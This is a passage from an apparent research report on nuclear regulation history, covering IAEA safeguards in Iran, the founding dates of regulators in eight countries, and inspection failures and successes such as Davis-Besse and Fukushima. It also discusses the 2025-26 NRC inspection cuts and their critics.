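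These arguments explain some of Iran's refusals better than others. The danger of another attack is a reason to keep people away from a damaged tunnel, but Iran also did not agree when the agency offered to examine the design of the new Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran. Thirteen of Iran's 22 declared facilities were not attacked in June 2025, yet in the months before the IAEA's June 2026 report, inspectors got into only the Bushehr nuclear power station. The agency maintains that Iran cannot legally suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, which may well be correct, but it has no way to enforce the agreement.

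The IAEA's statute requires its board to report a breach to the Security Council, but the governments on the board were slow to use this step, the only one they had. In a joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States explained that the board had repeatedly put off the report to give Iran time to change course. The board made the report on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after finding the breach, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto action in the Security Council, a problem Baruch had wanted to remove in 1946.

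The agency's most recent report, dated 13 November 2026, shows little improvement. Inspectors visited Bushehr in September but no other facility, and the agency still cannot rule out that Iran has diverted declared material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency doesn't know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains any uranium, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In the report, the agency encouraged Iran to readmit inspectors gradually.

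Six days later the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle prevented inspections of the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

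For most of Iran's sites, the agency now has to rely on satellite photographs that anyone can buy. Early in 2026 they showed vehicles regularly coming and going near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its uranium enriched to 60%. The photographs could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

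## Were nuclear regulators created early or late?

The IAEA opened in 1957, when commercial nuclear power had barely begun. National regulators are harder to date. In the United States, Congress gave officials the power to inspect atomic work in 1946, eleven years before the country's first nuclear power station began supplying a grid. The NRC, which was not responsible for promoting nuclear power, did not open until 1975, eighteen years after the station began supplying power.

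### Eight countries

The table gives four founding dates for each country and what prompted each. A power to inspect or demand information counts even if legislators meant it for finding bomb material. A safety body is any standing group whose job was reactor safety, even if it only gave advice and belonged to the developer. A legally independent regulator is legally separate from the bodies that develop or promote nuclear power. The last column gives the first reactor that regularly supplied a grid, excluding small experiments.

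| Country | Power to inspect or demand information | Reactor licensing | Safety body | Legally independent regulator | First grid power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1946: weapons control | 1954: private entry | 1947: accident risk at government reactors | 1975: public opposition, energy crisis | 1957 |
| Britain | 1946: weapons control | 1959: commercial stations, insurance, Windscale fire | 1960: the same | 1975: reorganisation | 1956 |
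| Canada | 1946: weapons control | 1957: a university's reactor | 1956: the same | 2000: reorganisation | 1962 |
| France | 1963: international treaties | 1963: the same | 1960: growing programme, foreign examples | 2006: demands for openness | 1959 |
| West Germany | From 1957 in some states, 1960 nationally: private entry | The same | 1958: first reactor projects | None: ministries regulate | 1961 |
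| Soviet Union | No public statute | 1990s, in Russia: new legal system | 1970s: growing programme | 1983, on paper: construction failures | 1954 |
| Japan | 1957: plans to import reactors | 1957: the same | By 1961: first power stations | 2012: Fukushima accident | 1963 |
| India | 1948: state control of materials | 1983: reorganisation | 1970s: first power stations | 2025: private entry | 1969 |

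Some of these dates are debatable. The Soviet dates are the least precise, because the state gave orders to its own ministries and published few of them. Britain's independent regulator could date from 2014, when ONR became a public corporation, rather than 1975, when the inspectors left the energy department. In France, the first inspectors with a legal right to enter civilian plants may have been Euratom's, since the Euratom treaty took effect in 1958, but they were checking for missing nuclear material, not safety defects.

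### Measuring the gap

The lag is the year the regulator was founded minus the year of a chosen starting event. A negative number means that the government acted before the event. The table below shows the lags for the United States and France, measured from the first chain reaction (1942), the first bomb (1945) and the year each country first supplied nuclear power to the grid.

| Founding date | US, from 1942 | US, from 1945 | US, from 1957 | France, from 1942 | France, from 1945 | France, from 1959 |
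|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to inspect | 4 | 1 | −11 | 21 | 18 | 4 |
| Licensing | 12 | 9 | −3 | 21 | 18 | 4 |
| Safety body | 5 | 2 | −10 | 18 | 15 | 1 |
| Independent regulator | 33 | 30 | 18 | 64 | 61 | 47 |

France was under German occupation in 1942 and had no reactor until 1948, so the first two clocks exaggerate how late it was to regulate. The result on the third clock depends on what counts as a power station. The 1959 French reactor, at Marcoule, mainly made plutonium for bombs. If the clock starts instead in 1963 with Chinon, the first station of the state electricity company EDF, French licensing arrived on time.

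Britain has the same problem. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's history *1950s* calls Calder Hall, which opened in 1956, the world's first full-scale commercial nuclear power station. But Calder Hall also made plutonium, and the 1959 Act did not apply to it because it belonged to the Atomic Energy Authority. The electricity boards' first stations started up in 1962, three years after the Act.

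Independent regulators came late, almost regardless of which starting date is used. Seven of the eight countries eventually created a regulator that was independent at least on paper, each at least 18 years after nuclear power first reached its grid. The median gap was 38 years.

### Who wanted a reactor?

Countries tended to introduce licensing early if someone other than the state's own developer wanted to build reactors. Governments that built all the reactors themselves saw little need for it.

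Canada is the clearest case. Its Atomic Energy Control Board had broad powers from 1946, but its first regulations, published in April 1947, contained no significant references to health and safety, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC)'s *Timeline*. Part of the core of the NRX research reactor at Chalk River melted in December 1952, but the board did not set up a safety committee until 1956, when McMaster University asked for permission to build a small reactor. The board's scientific advisory team then consisted of one man, according to the CNSC's history *Nuclear Regulation*.

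Until then, reactor operators had needed only a permit for the fuel. After the new committee's early meetings, the board began to inspect reactors and require approval to build and operate them. The committee did study the 1952 accident, and concluded that the quality of safety systems mattered more than their number. The board began to make designers assess those systems and check them often.

West Germany began building its first power reactor before its federal nuclear law took effect. The occupying powers prohibited nuclear work until 1955, and in October of that year the government set up an atomic ministry to catch up with other Western countries. *Fifty years of German nuclear legislation* reports that the first federal atomic bill failed in 1957 for lack of the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, so some states passed their own laws. The federal Act took effect on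 1 January 1960. The electrical company AEG had started building the reactor, at Kahl, 18 months earlier, in July 1958, according to *First grid feed-in from the Kahl experimental nuclear power plant* (2021), by the German nuclear trade association KernD. The atomic ministry appointed a Reactor Safety Commission of expert advisers, also in 1958 (Schneider, *Empfehlungen der Reaktor-Sicherheitskommission (RSK) 1975-1977*, 1978).

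The German Act listed promoting nuclear energy first among its purposes, ahead of protecting life and health. But Franzen (1982), in *The Nuclear Licensing and Supervisory Procedures for Nuclear Facilities*, points out that the Act also let officials refuse a licence to an applicant who had met every condition. The American Act of 1954 gave officials less freedom once a company had built its plant as agreed. The German states issued licences under the supervision of a federal minister. In 1972 this supervision passed to the interior minister, which separated it from the people developing reactors, but Germany never created a single independent agency.

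In France, the state's Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) built the early reactors and checked them itself. In January 1960 it created the first French safety commission (Mangeon and Bouchain, 2024, *En quête d'archives*). ASN, France's later nuclear safety authority, says the commission drew on American, British and Canadian examples. The commission reviewed its first written safety report in 1962, for EDF's station at Chinon. EDF was also a state body but was separate from the CEA, so one organisation was now examining another's plans.

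Worry about accidents seems to have played a smaller part in the French decree of December 1963. According to the radiation protection institute IRSN, the Euratom treaty and the 1960 Paris Convention on liability for nuclear accidents had obliged France at least to list its nuclear installations. As in Britain, liability rules helped bring about a system for preventing accidents.

Japan passed its licensing law in 1957, when its electricity companies were preparing to import reactors. The atomic energy commission that planned the nuclear programme also had experts review the reactor designs. In 1974 the nuclear-powered ship *Mutsu* leaked radiation on its first voyage, and the public reaction led the government to create a separate Nuclear Safety Commission in 1978. The new commission mostly double-checked the ministries' work, and the ministry that promoted nuclear power kept authority over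 power stations until 2012.

India and the Soviet Union, where the state built everything, were slower. India's Department of Atomic Energy ran its reactors for years before the government set up the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board in 1983. The board reported to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman also headed the department. Parliament put the board into law only in December 2025, in the same act that opened nuclear power to private companies. The Soviet government created a state committee for nuclear safety in 1983, after serious construction failures at Atommash, a factory for reactor parts. The committee had little power over the ministries that ran the plants, and the Chernobyl accident happened less than three years after it was created.

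### Why independence took so long

A government could license reactors while keeping control of the regulator, and several governments only partly separated regulating nuclear energy from promoting it. In 1954 Canada transferred its research programme from the control board to Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state company. *Regulation of the Complete Fuel Cycle* (Boyd, 1978), a paper by a board official, dates the separation of regulation from promotion to that year. But both bodies answered to the same minister, and Chalmers Mackenzie, who led the board from 1948 to 1961, was also AECL's president for part of that time. The board had also obtained government money to promote nuclear research at universities.

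In November 1977 Canadian ministers introduced a bill to put the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, under a different minister from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). The bill stalled, and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission did not replace the board until May 2000. The Parliament of Canada's summary of the law that created the commission says the old Act had covered both regulation and development. No single accident prompted the change.

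Fuel melted at France's Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux station in October 1969, and ASN says this led to the creation of a small inspection service in the industry ministry in 1973. But the accident can't have put much pressure on ministers, because EDF's and the CEA's experts considered it exceptional, and *Le Monde*'s report of an "incident" drew no particular reaction. The inspectors' technical experts remained inside the CEA until 2002.

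The Chernobyl accident in 1986 strengthened the case for a more independent regulator, but French legislators took another twenty years to create one. *Controle des activites nucleaires*, by Energethique, an association of retired CEA staff, attributes the 2006 law to growing demands for openness since the early 1980s. Accidents seem to have brought independence sooner in Japan and perhaps in France, while the United States separated its regulator before a serious accident at a commercial plant frightened the public.

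### Steamboats, medicines and aircraft

American steamboats were in regular use for three decades before Congress required inspections. Robert Fulton's *Clermont* sailed up the Hudson in 1807, and the first federal inspection law followed in 1838, after boiler explosions had killed many passengers. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 article in the Washington University Law Review, describes that law as weak. Local judges appointed the inspectors, and each inspector decided what "safe" meant. Congress set detailed standards in 1852 and created a national inspection service in 1871, 64 years after Fulton's voyage.

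Unlike the nuclear laws, the steamboat law barred anyone with a financial interest in building steamboats from inspecting them. Judges then struggled to find inspectors, because most people who understood boilers made money from them. Nuclear engineers were also scarce in 1954, but Congress then accepted inspectors with conflicts of interest, rather than unqualified ones as it had in 1838.

Medicines are much older than any drug law, so there is no obvious date from which to measure how long regulation took to arrive. In 1906 Congress made it illegal to sell mislabelled or adulterated drugs, but manufacturers did not have to show that a drug was safe, and officials had to find dangerous ones after they went on sale. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred Americans, and the following year Congress began requiring evidence of safety before a drug could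 be sold.

In aviation the gap was 23 years, from the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 to 1926, when Congress required licences for pilots and aircraft. Manufacturers had asked for the law because they thought passengers and insurers would not trust an unregulated industry. The Commerce Department had to encourage aviation as well as regulate it, and the Federal Aviation Administration kept a version of that double role until 1996. So nuclear power was not unusual in having a regulator that was also supposed to help the industry.

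Nuclear licensing began early compared with the inspection of steamboats and aircraft. The United States, Canada, West Germany and Japan all had a licensing system for reactors before one supplied power to their grids, while Americans travelled by steamboat and aircraft for decades before either had inspectors. This is partly because governments had built the first reactors themselves, in secret and for war, so they already knew about the technology when they began to regulate it. The early steamboats belonged to private businessmen whom nobody in Washington was watching.

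### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who taught technology policy at Aston University, described a problem with regulating new technologies. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its harms to justify changing it or to choose the right change. By the time they know, so many people have built their businesses and habits around it that control is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can correct cheaply when they turn out to be wrong. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

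Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, usually called the Red Flag Act, illustrates the risk of acting early. Parliament required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag, and limited the vehicle's speed to four miles an hour, or two in towns. Legislators were thinking of steam engines that weighed up to fourteen tons and had already caused fatal accidents. But the rule also covered the one-ton motor cars of the 1890s, which nobody in 1865 had foreseen. Poor foresight was only part of the problem, since horse-carriage operators and railways had lobbied for the Act.

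Parts of the nuclear record fit the dilemma well. The AEC could have stopped the Michigan breeder reactor cheaply only in 1956, before it could tell whether the design was dangerous. Canada's radioactive waste is another example. In the mid-1970s officials found contamination in the town of Port Hope, mostly from people misusing waste from the uranium refinery there twenty or thirty years earlier, and they found more contamination elsewhere. Boyd explains that the control board had to lead the clean-up largely because those responsible had disappeared or could not be identified.

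But governments had seen the most frightening harm from atomic energy, the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, before they passed any of the laws. They therefore took control early and with great confidence, and aimed their rules at that danger. They learned very little about stuck valves or hot graphite from rules for tracking uranium and keeping secrets. Knowing about the bomb may even have distracted them from other dangers, though the Canadian regulations of 1947 are only suggestive evidence of that.

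Control was also harder in the early years than the dilemma implies. Collingridge's argument works best for a technology that starts with few supporters and gains more as it spreads. Nuclear technology had the support of presidents, prime ministers and generals from the start, so a safety official who wanted to close a plutonium reactor in 1950 would have been opposing the national defence programme. Some controls became politically easier later, when the weapons were less urgent and ordinary companies owned the reactors. Britain's inspectors stopped construction at Hartlepool in the early 1970s, and gained authority over the Atomic Energy Authority's remaining sites only in the 1990s.

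The Hartlepool redesign showed that late control was expensive, as Collingridge would have expected. Large reactors do badly by his test of whether mistakes are cheap to correct, because they take years to build and each requires an enormous investment.

### Did an early start help?

The best evidence that nuclear regulators were created early is that the AEC's safety committee had been reviewing government reactors for seven years before Congress allowed private ones. When companies applied, the AEC already had a method for questioning them, which other countries could copy. France did so before EDF's first station was running. American companies that owned power reactors needed a licence from the start, so they had no unregulated period like the steamboat owners' 31 years without inspection. Reactors that the AEC owned were exempt, including the one at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which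 a private company ran under contract and which began supplying the grid in 1957.

A regulator's founding date can be a poor guide to when it starts regulating, as Canada shows. Its board had the power to regulate uranium mining from 1946, but it issued no health and safety rules of any kind until 1960. It left mine safety essentially to the provinces, although uranium miners were among the workers most exposed to radiation. In 1976 an Ontario inquiry found that control of radiation in the mines had been inadequate, partly because it was unclear which government was responsible. The board brought uranium mines into its ordinary licensing system only in January 1978.

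Early regulators were also close to the industry's promoters. According to the NRC's own history, the AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements so heavy that they would inhibit the industry's growth, and critics in the 1960s thought its rules on reactor safety, radiation and plant siting were too weak. This closeness probably came from the state's own stake in nuclear power, which would have existed whenever regulation began. The early start, when promoters employed nearly all the experts, is a less likely explanation, because France and Japan began regulating later than the United States and took longer to create an independent regulator.

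A country that starts a nuclear program now can avoid the problem. The United Arab Emirates set up a legally separate nuclear regulator in 2009, eleven years before its first reactor supplied power. The country could hire experienced foreign inspectors and buy a reactor design that South Korean regulators had already examined, neither of which was possible in 1946. Its example shows that a country can create an independent regulator before it has a working reactor, but not that the first nuclear countries could have done so.

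Eight countries are too few to separate the effect of an early start from the effects of other differences between them, such as reactor design, wealth and secrecy. The countries are also not independent cases, because governments copied one another's laws and reacted to the same accidents. Serious accidents are so rare that a country with a poor regulator may have avoided one by luck.

Choosing nuclear power as a precedent can introduce another bias. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, found that researchers seeking lessons for artificial intelligence had mostly picked their case studies by intuition. They scored US federal agencies on five measures, such as the share of staff with doctorates and the number of restrictions in their rules. The NRC ranked in the top 5%, so it was a reasonable choice, but the Environmental Protection Agency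 scored highest and several financial regulators also scored above the NRC. None of the five measures covered whether an agency was founded early or late.

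## Did inspection powers reveal danger in time?

Inspectors have caught serious faults before anyone was hurt, but regulators have also had full access to plants where a hazard grew for years. In the worst cases, somebody already had the evidence but either did not understand it or did not want to force an expensive shutdown.

### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, came close to a much worse accident 25 years later. In March 2002, workers were repairing cracked tubes that carry the control-rod machinery through the lid of the reactor vessel. They found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid. Acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, and only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the cooling water. The lining had bulged and begun to crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had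 failed, the core would probably have melted. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, the workers found the hole by chance.

Operators add boric acid to the cooling water to help control the chain reaction. At Davis-Besse the water had leaked through the cracked tubes and left the acid on the hot lid. *Nuclear Regulation* (General Accounting Office, 2004), a report by Congress's auditors, reconstructs what the NRC's inspectors had seen. From late 1998 so much acid settled around the containment building that the company cleaned the air coolers 28 times in about two and a half years, which it had seldom needed to do before. The filters on the radiation monitors, which used to last a month, clogged hundreds of times and contained rust. A company official said that in 2000 he showed one of the two resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust-coloured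 acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember it, but said he would not have thought it important.

The inspectors therefore had all the access they needed. They did not know what acid and rust together could mean, and they assumed that the company would clean the lid before restarting the reactor. The company's paperwork later incorrectly indicated that it had. Specialists elsewhere in the NRC might have recognised the danger, but inspectors passed on only what they considered important. The regional inspector who oversaw the 2000 shutdown had not heard of the NRC's own warnings about boric acid. In 1999, to save effort, the NRC had also closed the office it had set up to look for patterns in reports from different plants.

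The NRC's thresholds made the signs easier to ignore. The NRC allowed up to one gallon a minute of unexplained leakage, while the leak that made the hole was probably about 0.025 gallons a minute. Unexplained leakage at the plant had risen to two to four times its old level, but inspectors did not press the company because the leakage was still well within the limit. From 2000 the NRC also told inspectors to leave minor issues out of their reports, and they stopped reporting the acid and rust. The NRC gave the plant its best rating, green, until the workers found the hole.

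### Six more weeks

The NRC eventually asked for the inspection that exposed the damage. After another plant found cracked tubes in 2001, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required shutting down the reactor, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refuelled at the end of March 2002.

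NRC staff had good reason to refuse. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes and leaks, and in September the staff judged that Davis-Besse met only one of the five safety principles they were using. They drafted an order to shut the plant, but in November they agreed to let it run until 16 February.

NRC (2003) contains both the conclusions of the inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, and the commissioners' rebuttal. The inspector general found that a desire to save FirstEnergy money had largely driven the delay, and that the NRC seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would shut a plant. The auditors likewise described how the NRC wanted proof of a leak before ordering a shutdown, but could get that proof only by shutting the plant and looking.

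The commissioners called most of the findings unfair. They denied that the NRC required absolute proof. They pointed out that the agency's specialists had unanimously judged the delay safe enough, that the cracks fell within the range those specialists had predicted, and that nobody at the agency had known about the hole. They accepted only that the staff should have written down their reasons sooner and understood the company's extra precautions better.

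The commissioners were right to object to hindsight, but an accurate prediction about cracks offered little reassurance because the main danger was corrosion. The auditors' consultants also found that the staff had underestimated the risk, and that even the staff's low estimate exceeded what the NRC generally accepted. In 2004 the NRC calculated that the lid might have lasted between two and thirteen months beyond 16 February. If it had lasted only two, FirstEnergy's original plan would have left a margin of about two weeks.

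The staff also had false information, because FirstEnergy had led them to believe that its earlier inspections of the lid were more thorough than they were. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million in 2005. In January 2006 FirstEnergy admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and it agreed to pay another $28 million. Juries later convicted two former employees. Repairs and replacement electricity after the corrosion had cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, far more than it paid for misleading the NRC.

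France and Japan had taken cracked tubes more seriously, with measures that American regulators could also have required. France required plants to remove the insulation and examine the tubes at every refuelling, and Japan replaced its most vulnerable lids before anyone had found a crack in them.

### Tokyo Electric's whistleblower

Japan's regulators were much less careful about checking records. In 1989 Kei Sugaoka, who inspected reactors for General Electric, found cracks in a steam dryer at Tokyo Electric's Fukushima Daiichi plant. The dryer removes water droplets from steam before it reaches the turbine. In 2000, after General Electric laid him off, he wrote to Japan's trade ministry, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, to say that Tokyo Electric had concealed the damage.

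Parliament had recently passed a law to protect nuclear whistleblowers after a fatal accident at a fuel plant. But officials gave Sugaoka's name to Tokyo Electric and asked the company to investigate itself. The public heard nothing for two years. In August 2002 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, by then the ministry's regulator, announced 29 suspected cases of false inspection and repair records at three plants. Tokyo Electric's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks.

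Investigators then found more serious misconduct at a Fukushima reactor, where staff had pumped air into the containment vessel in 1991 and 1992 so that it would pass a leak test. The government suspended the reactor's operation for a year. Officials had relied on a scheduled test, which gave the company time to prepare.

The rules had encouraged some of the lying. Japan had no standard for how large a crack a reactor could safely run with, so engineers who reported a harmless one might have had to repair it to the standard of a new plant. Many of the hidden cracks were probably not dangerous. The government introduced a standard in 2003, which gave engineers less reason to hide small defects. Restoring workers' willingness to report wrongdoing was harder, because anyone who knew what had happened to Sugaoka had good reason to keep quiet.

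### What the regulator knew about Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi's outside power, and a tsunami flooded most of its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament set up an independent commission under the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, with the power to demand documents. In July 2012 the commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tokyo Electric.

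The commission found that both the company and the safety agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all its electricity. The main buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea. In 2008 the company's engineers calculated that a tsunami might reach 15.7 metres, but managers asked for more studies instead of building defences. The company gave the agency that figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck.

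No inspector could have discovered this by walking around the plant, because the evidence was a calculation in an office. The agency could have demanded the calculation much earlier, but it let the company postpone a review of its earthquake and tsunami defences. The agency's officials belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, knew less than the companies, and worried that stricter rules would help people suing to close reactors. Carpenter and Moss set a strict standard for calling a regulator captured, and this case probably meets it, since the commission documented repeated lobbying by the power companies to weaken or delay new rules.

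In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is outside the ministry, replaced the agency. Unlike its predecessor, it can apply new safety standards to old reactors, and it required every reactor to meet them before restarting. Since April 2020 its inspectors have been able to enter plants and see documents freely, whereas much of their earlier work was scheduled checks. In November 2024 it refused a restart for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor. Its reviewers had earlier noticed that the owner had altered geological data in the application.

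### The inspector at Chernobyl

Soviet reactor designers knew by 1983 that inserting the control rods in a Chernobyl-type reactor could briefly increase its power instead of reducing it. They did not fix the problem promptly or explain it properly to the operators. On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button while the reactor was unstable, and it exploded.

The state's new and largely powerless inspectorate had an inspector at the plant, and a Soviet court later sentenced him to two years in prison for negligence. He may have been negligent, but a more diligent inspector would still have needed someone to tell him about the rods, and his agency would have needed the power to stop the reactor.

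### A flood in Nebraska

Successful inspections are harder to study, because nobody can be sure what would have happened without them. Fort Calhoun, a nuclear plant on the Missouri River in Nebraska, is one of the better examples. In 2010 the NRC concluded that the plant could not keep out the worst flood it was supposed to withstand. The plant's flood plan relied partly on stacking sandbags on top of thin steel floodgates. The owner disagreed at first, then improved the flood defences.

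In June 2011 the river surrounded the plant for weeks. The reactor was already shut for refuelling, and workers kept its fuel cool. The water did not reach the highest levels the inspectors had worried about, so the old defences might also have held. But the inspectors had found the weakness before the flood by using a design calculation and looking at the barriers. The NRC later found other problems and did not let the plant restart until December 2013.

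Regulators have also shut working reactors on suspicion. In October 2016 the French authority ordered the state electricity company, EDF, to stop five reactors within three months to test whether steel parts contained too much carbon. An earlier defect had prompted an audit of the forge that made many such parts, and the audit had found false manufacturing records going back decades. EDF lost a good deal of winter electricity to the tests, but the authority ordered them without requiring the absolute proof that the NRC's inspector general thought American staff had wanted.

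Most inspections find much less dramatic faults. *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (Marzano, 2026) lists poor preventive maintenance, inadequate testing and weak control of design changes among recent findings. Matthew Marzano, one of the NRC's five commissioners, argues that engineering inspections should not be judged by how serious their findings are, because they look for equipment that is close to failing rather than already broken.

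### Safer plants and fewer inspectors

American plants seem to have become safer since 2000. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) reports that accident precursors, events that significantly raise the chance of core damage, fell by about 60% over 25 years. Unplanned reactor shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the early 2000s, despite a slight recent rise. Serious inspection findings fell by about 70% after 2014, partly because the NRC changed how it scored security problems.

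The precursor figures are probably the best evidence, because the NRC has defined a precursor in roughly the same way throughout. But they don't show whether inspections caused the improvement. Better maintenance and new equipment also helped, and there was no comparison group of reactors without inspectors. Mike King, the NRC's top staff official, used the trend to argue for fewer inspections, noting that routine inspection had fallen only from 2,165 hours a year per site to 2,012. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* notes, however, that the hours had risen to nearly 2,400 between 2007 and 2012, so some of the improvement happened while the NRC was inspecting more.

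Good ratings are also weak evidence that a reactor has no hidden problems. In 2025, 90 of 95 American reactors were in the NRC's top performance category, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. Davis-Besse would have had a similarly good rating in 2001.

Inspections are cheap compared with the accidents they might prevent. The NRC bills its staff's time at a little over $300 an hour, so 2,012 hours of inspection at one site cost roughly $600,000 a year. Davis-Besse's owner paid nearly that much to replace one day's electricity during an ordinary shutdown in 2000. The NRC has decided to cut inspection hours by 38%, which would save perhaps $13 million a year across the country's fifty-odd sites. The 2002 shutdown at Davis-Besse cost about as much as fifty years of those savings.

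This comparison leaves out the time inspectors spend preparing and plant staff spend answering them, which could be worth several times as much. It also assumes that more hours would prevent such failures, but Davis-Besse happened when the NRC was inspecting more than it plans to now. The industry's trade association has also complained about less tangible burdens. Power Magazine reports that the association asked the NRC to stop issuing press releases about findings of low safety significance.

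Long shutdowns can do much more harm than inspections. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), estimated that higher electricity prices after Japan closed its reactors led people to heat their homes less, and that more people died as a result than from the Fukushima accident itself. This is a serious argument against keeping reactors shut longer than necessary, but a weaker one against inspecting them, since inspectors who find a fault early can make the shutdown shorter.

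### The American overhaul of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to weigh economic and national-security benefits alongside safety. The order's main justification, according to Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026), is that the government authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two new ones have entered commercial operation since. Regulation cannot explain the whole decline, because electricity demand also grew more slowly than utilities had expected and high interest rates made reactors expensive to build. Congress had already asked for more efficient inspection in a bipartisan 2024 law.

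In March 2026 the commissioners approved the 38% cut in routine inspection hours. They kept the resident inspectors but reduced visits by specialists from the regional offices. Staff had proposed abolishing the team inspection that checks whether a company finds and fixes its own faults, but the commissioners kept it, with a smaller team that visits every three years (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). They cut engineering inspections more than staff had proposed, from every year to every three years. Marzano and Bradley Crowell, both nominated by President Biden, had approved most of the plan but wanted to keep annual engineering inspections.

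Some of these changes are directly relevant to what went wrong at Davis-Besse. Inspectors will spend less time reviewing boric acid corrosion. The NRC will record fewer findings of very low significance, although companies must still correct the faults. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says that inspectors will work remotely when documents and interviews are sufficient. At Davis-Besse, each sign looked minor on its own, and the documents wrongly indicated that the lid was clean. However, the NRC now requires much more thorough examinations of reactor lids than it did in 2001, so the same fault would be harder to miss.

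The NRC is also giving companies more responsibility for testing their guards. It will stop leading mock attacks on plants by 2028 and will instead observe drills that the companies run, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

Other changes affect the advice and evidence the NRC gets before it issues a licence. Applicants can now reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Energy and Defense Departments. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that opponents feared some of the data would be classified and so hard for outsiders to check. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently. A November 2026 rule sets strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings (National Law Review, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026).

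The reactor safeguards committee, which began under Edward Teller in 1947, is also set to lose some of its work. Under another November rule, the NRC would no longer have to send the committee licence renewal applications, and the committee would stop reviewing the agency's safety research every three years. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change, saying it reflected the committee's mission to advise on new technology. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would let the experts concentrate on new and important safety questions.

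### The critics

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue against the overhaul in *Fission for Algorithms*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They object that a February 2025 order lets the White House budget office oversee rules from agencies that used to be independent, and that the licensing deadlines apply even to designs with no safety record. They also see a conflict of interest, because AI companies want reactors to power their data centres and some are investing in the firms that would build the reactors.

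Their argument about independence is the strongest. In June 2025 Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without publicly giving a reason, although the 1974 Act lists the grounds for removal. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told CNN that political influence on a regulator puts the whole country at risk, and cited Fukushima (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency*). The comparison is fair as a warning, but the Japanese regulator had belonged for years to a ministry that promoted nuclear power, while the NRC still has its own staff and legal powers, and its commissioners still publish their disagreements.

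Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that politicians are using an AI arms race as a pretext to discard safety standards. This is harder to show, because Congress had asked for faster licensing before the order and many people want more nuclear power for other reasons. But there is a link to AI, since Nieh told senators in 2026 that America urgently needed more energy because of AI data centres and industrial growth, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

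The dispute over radiation is partly scientific. Regulators have long assumed that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level, and have therefore required companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable," even when they are already below the legal limits. The 2025 order called for different, "science-based" limits. Critics of the assumption argue that the evidence of harm at very low doses is weak or inconclusive. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that these critics often pick their data selectively, and that international scientific bodies have weighed the evidence and still consider the assumption the most reasonable one available. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to replace the "as low as reasonably achievable" requirement with fixed thresholds and to let companies average some workers' doses over several years.

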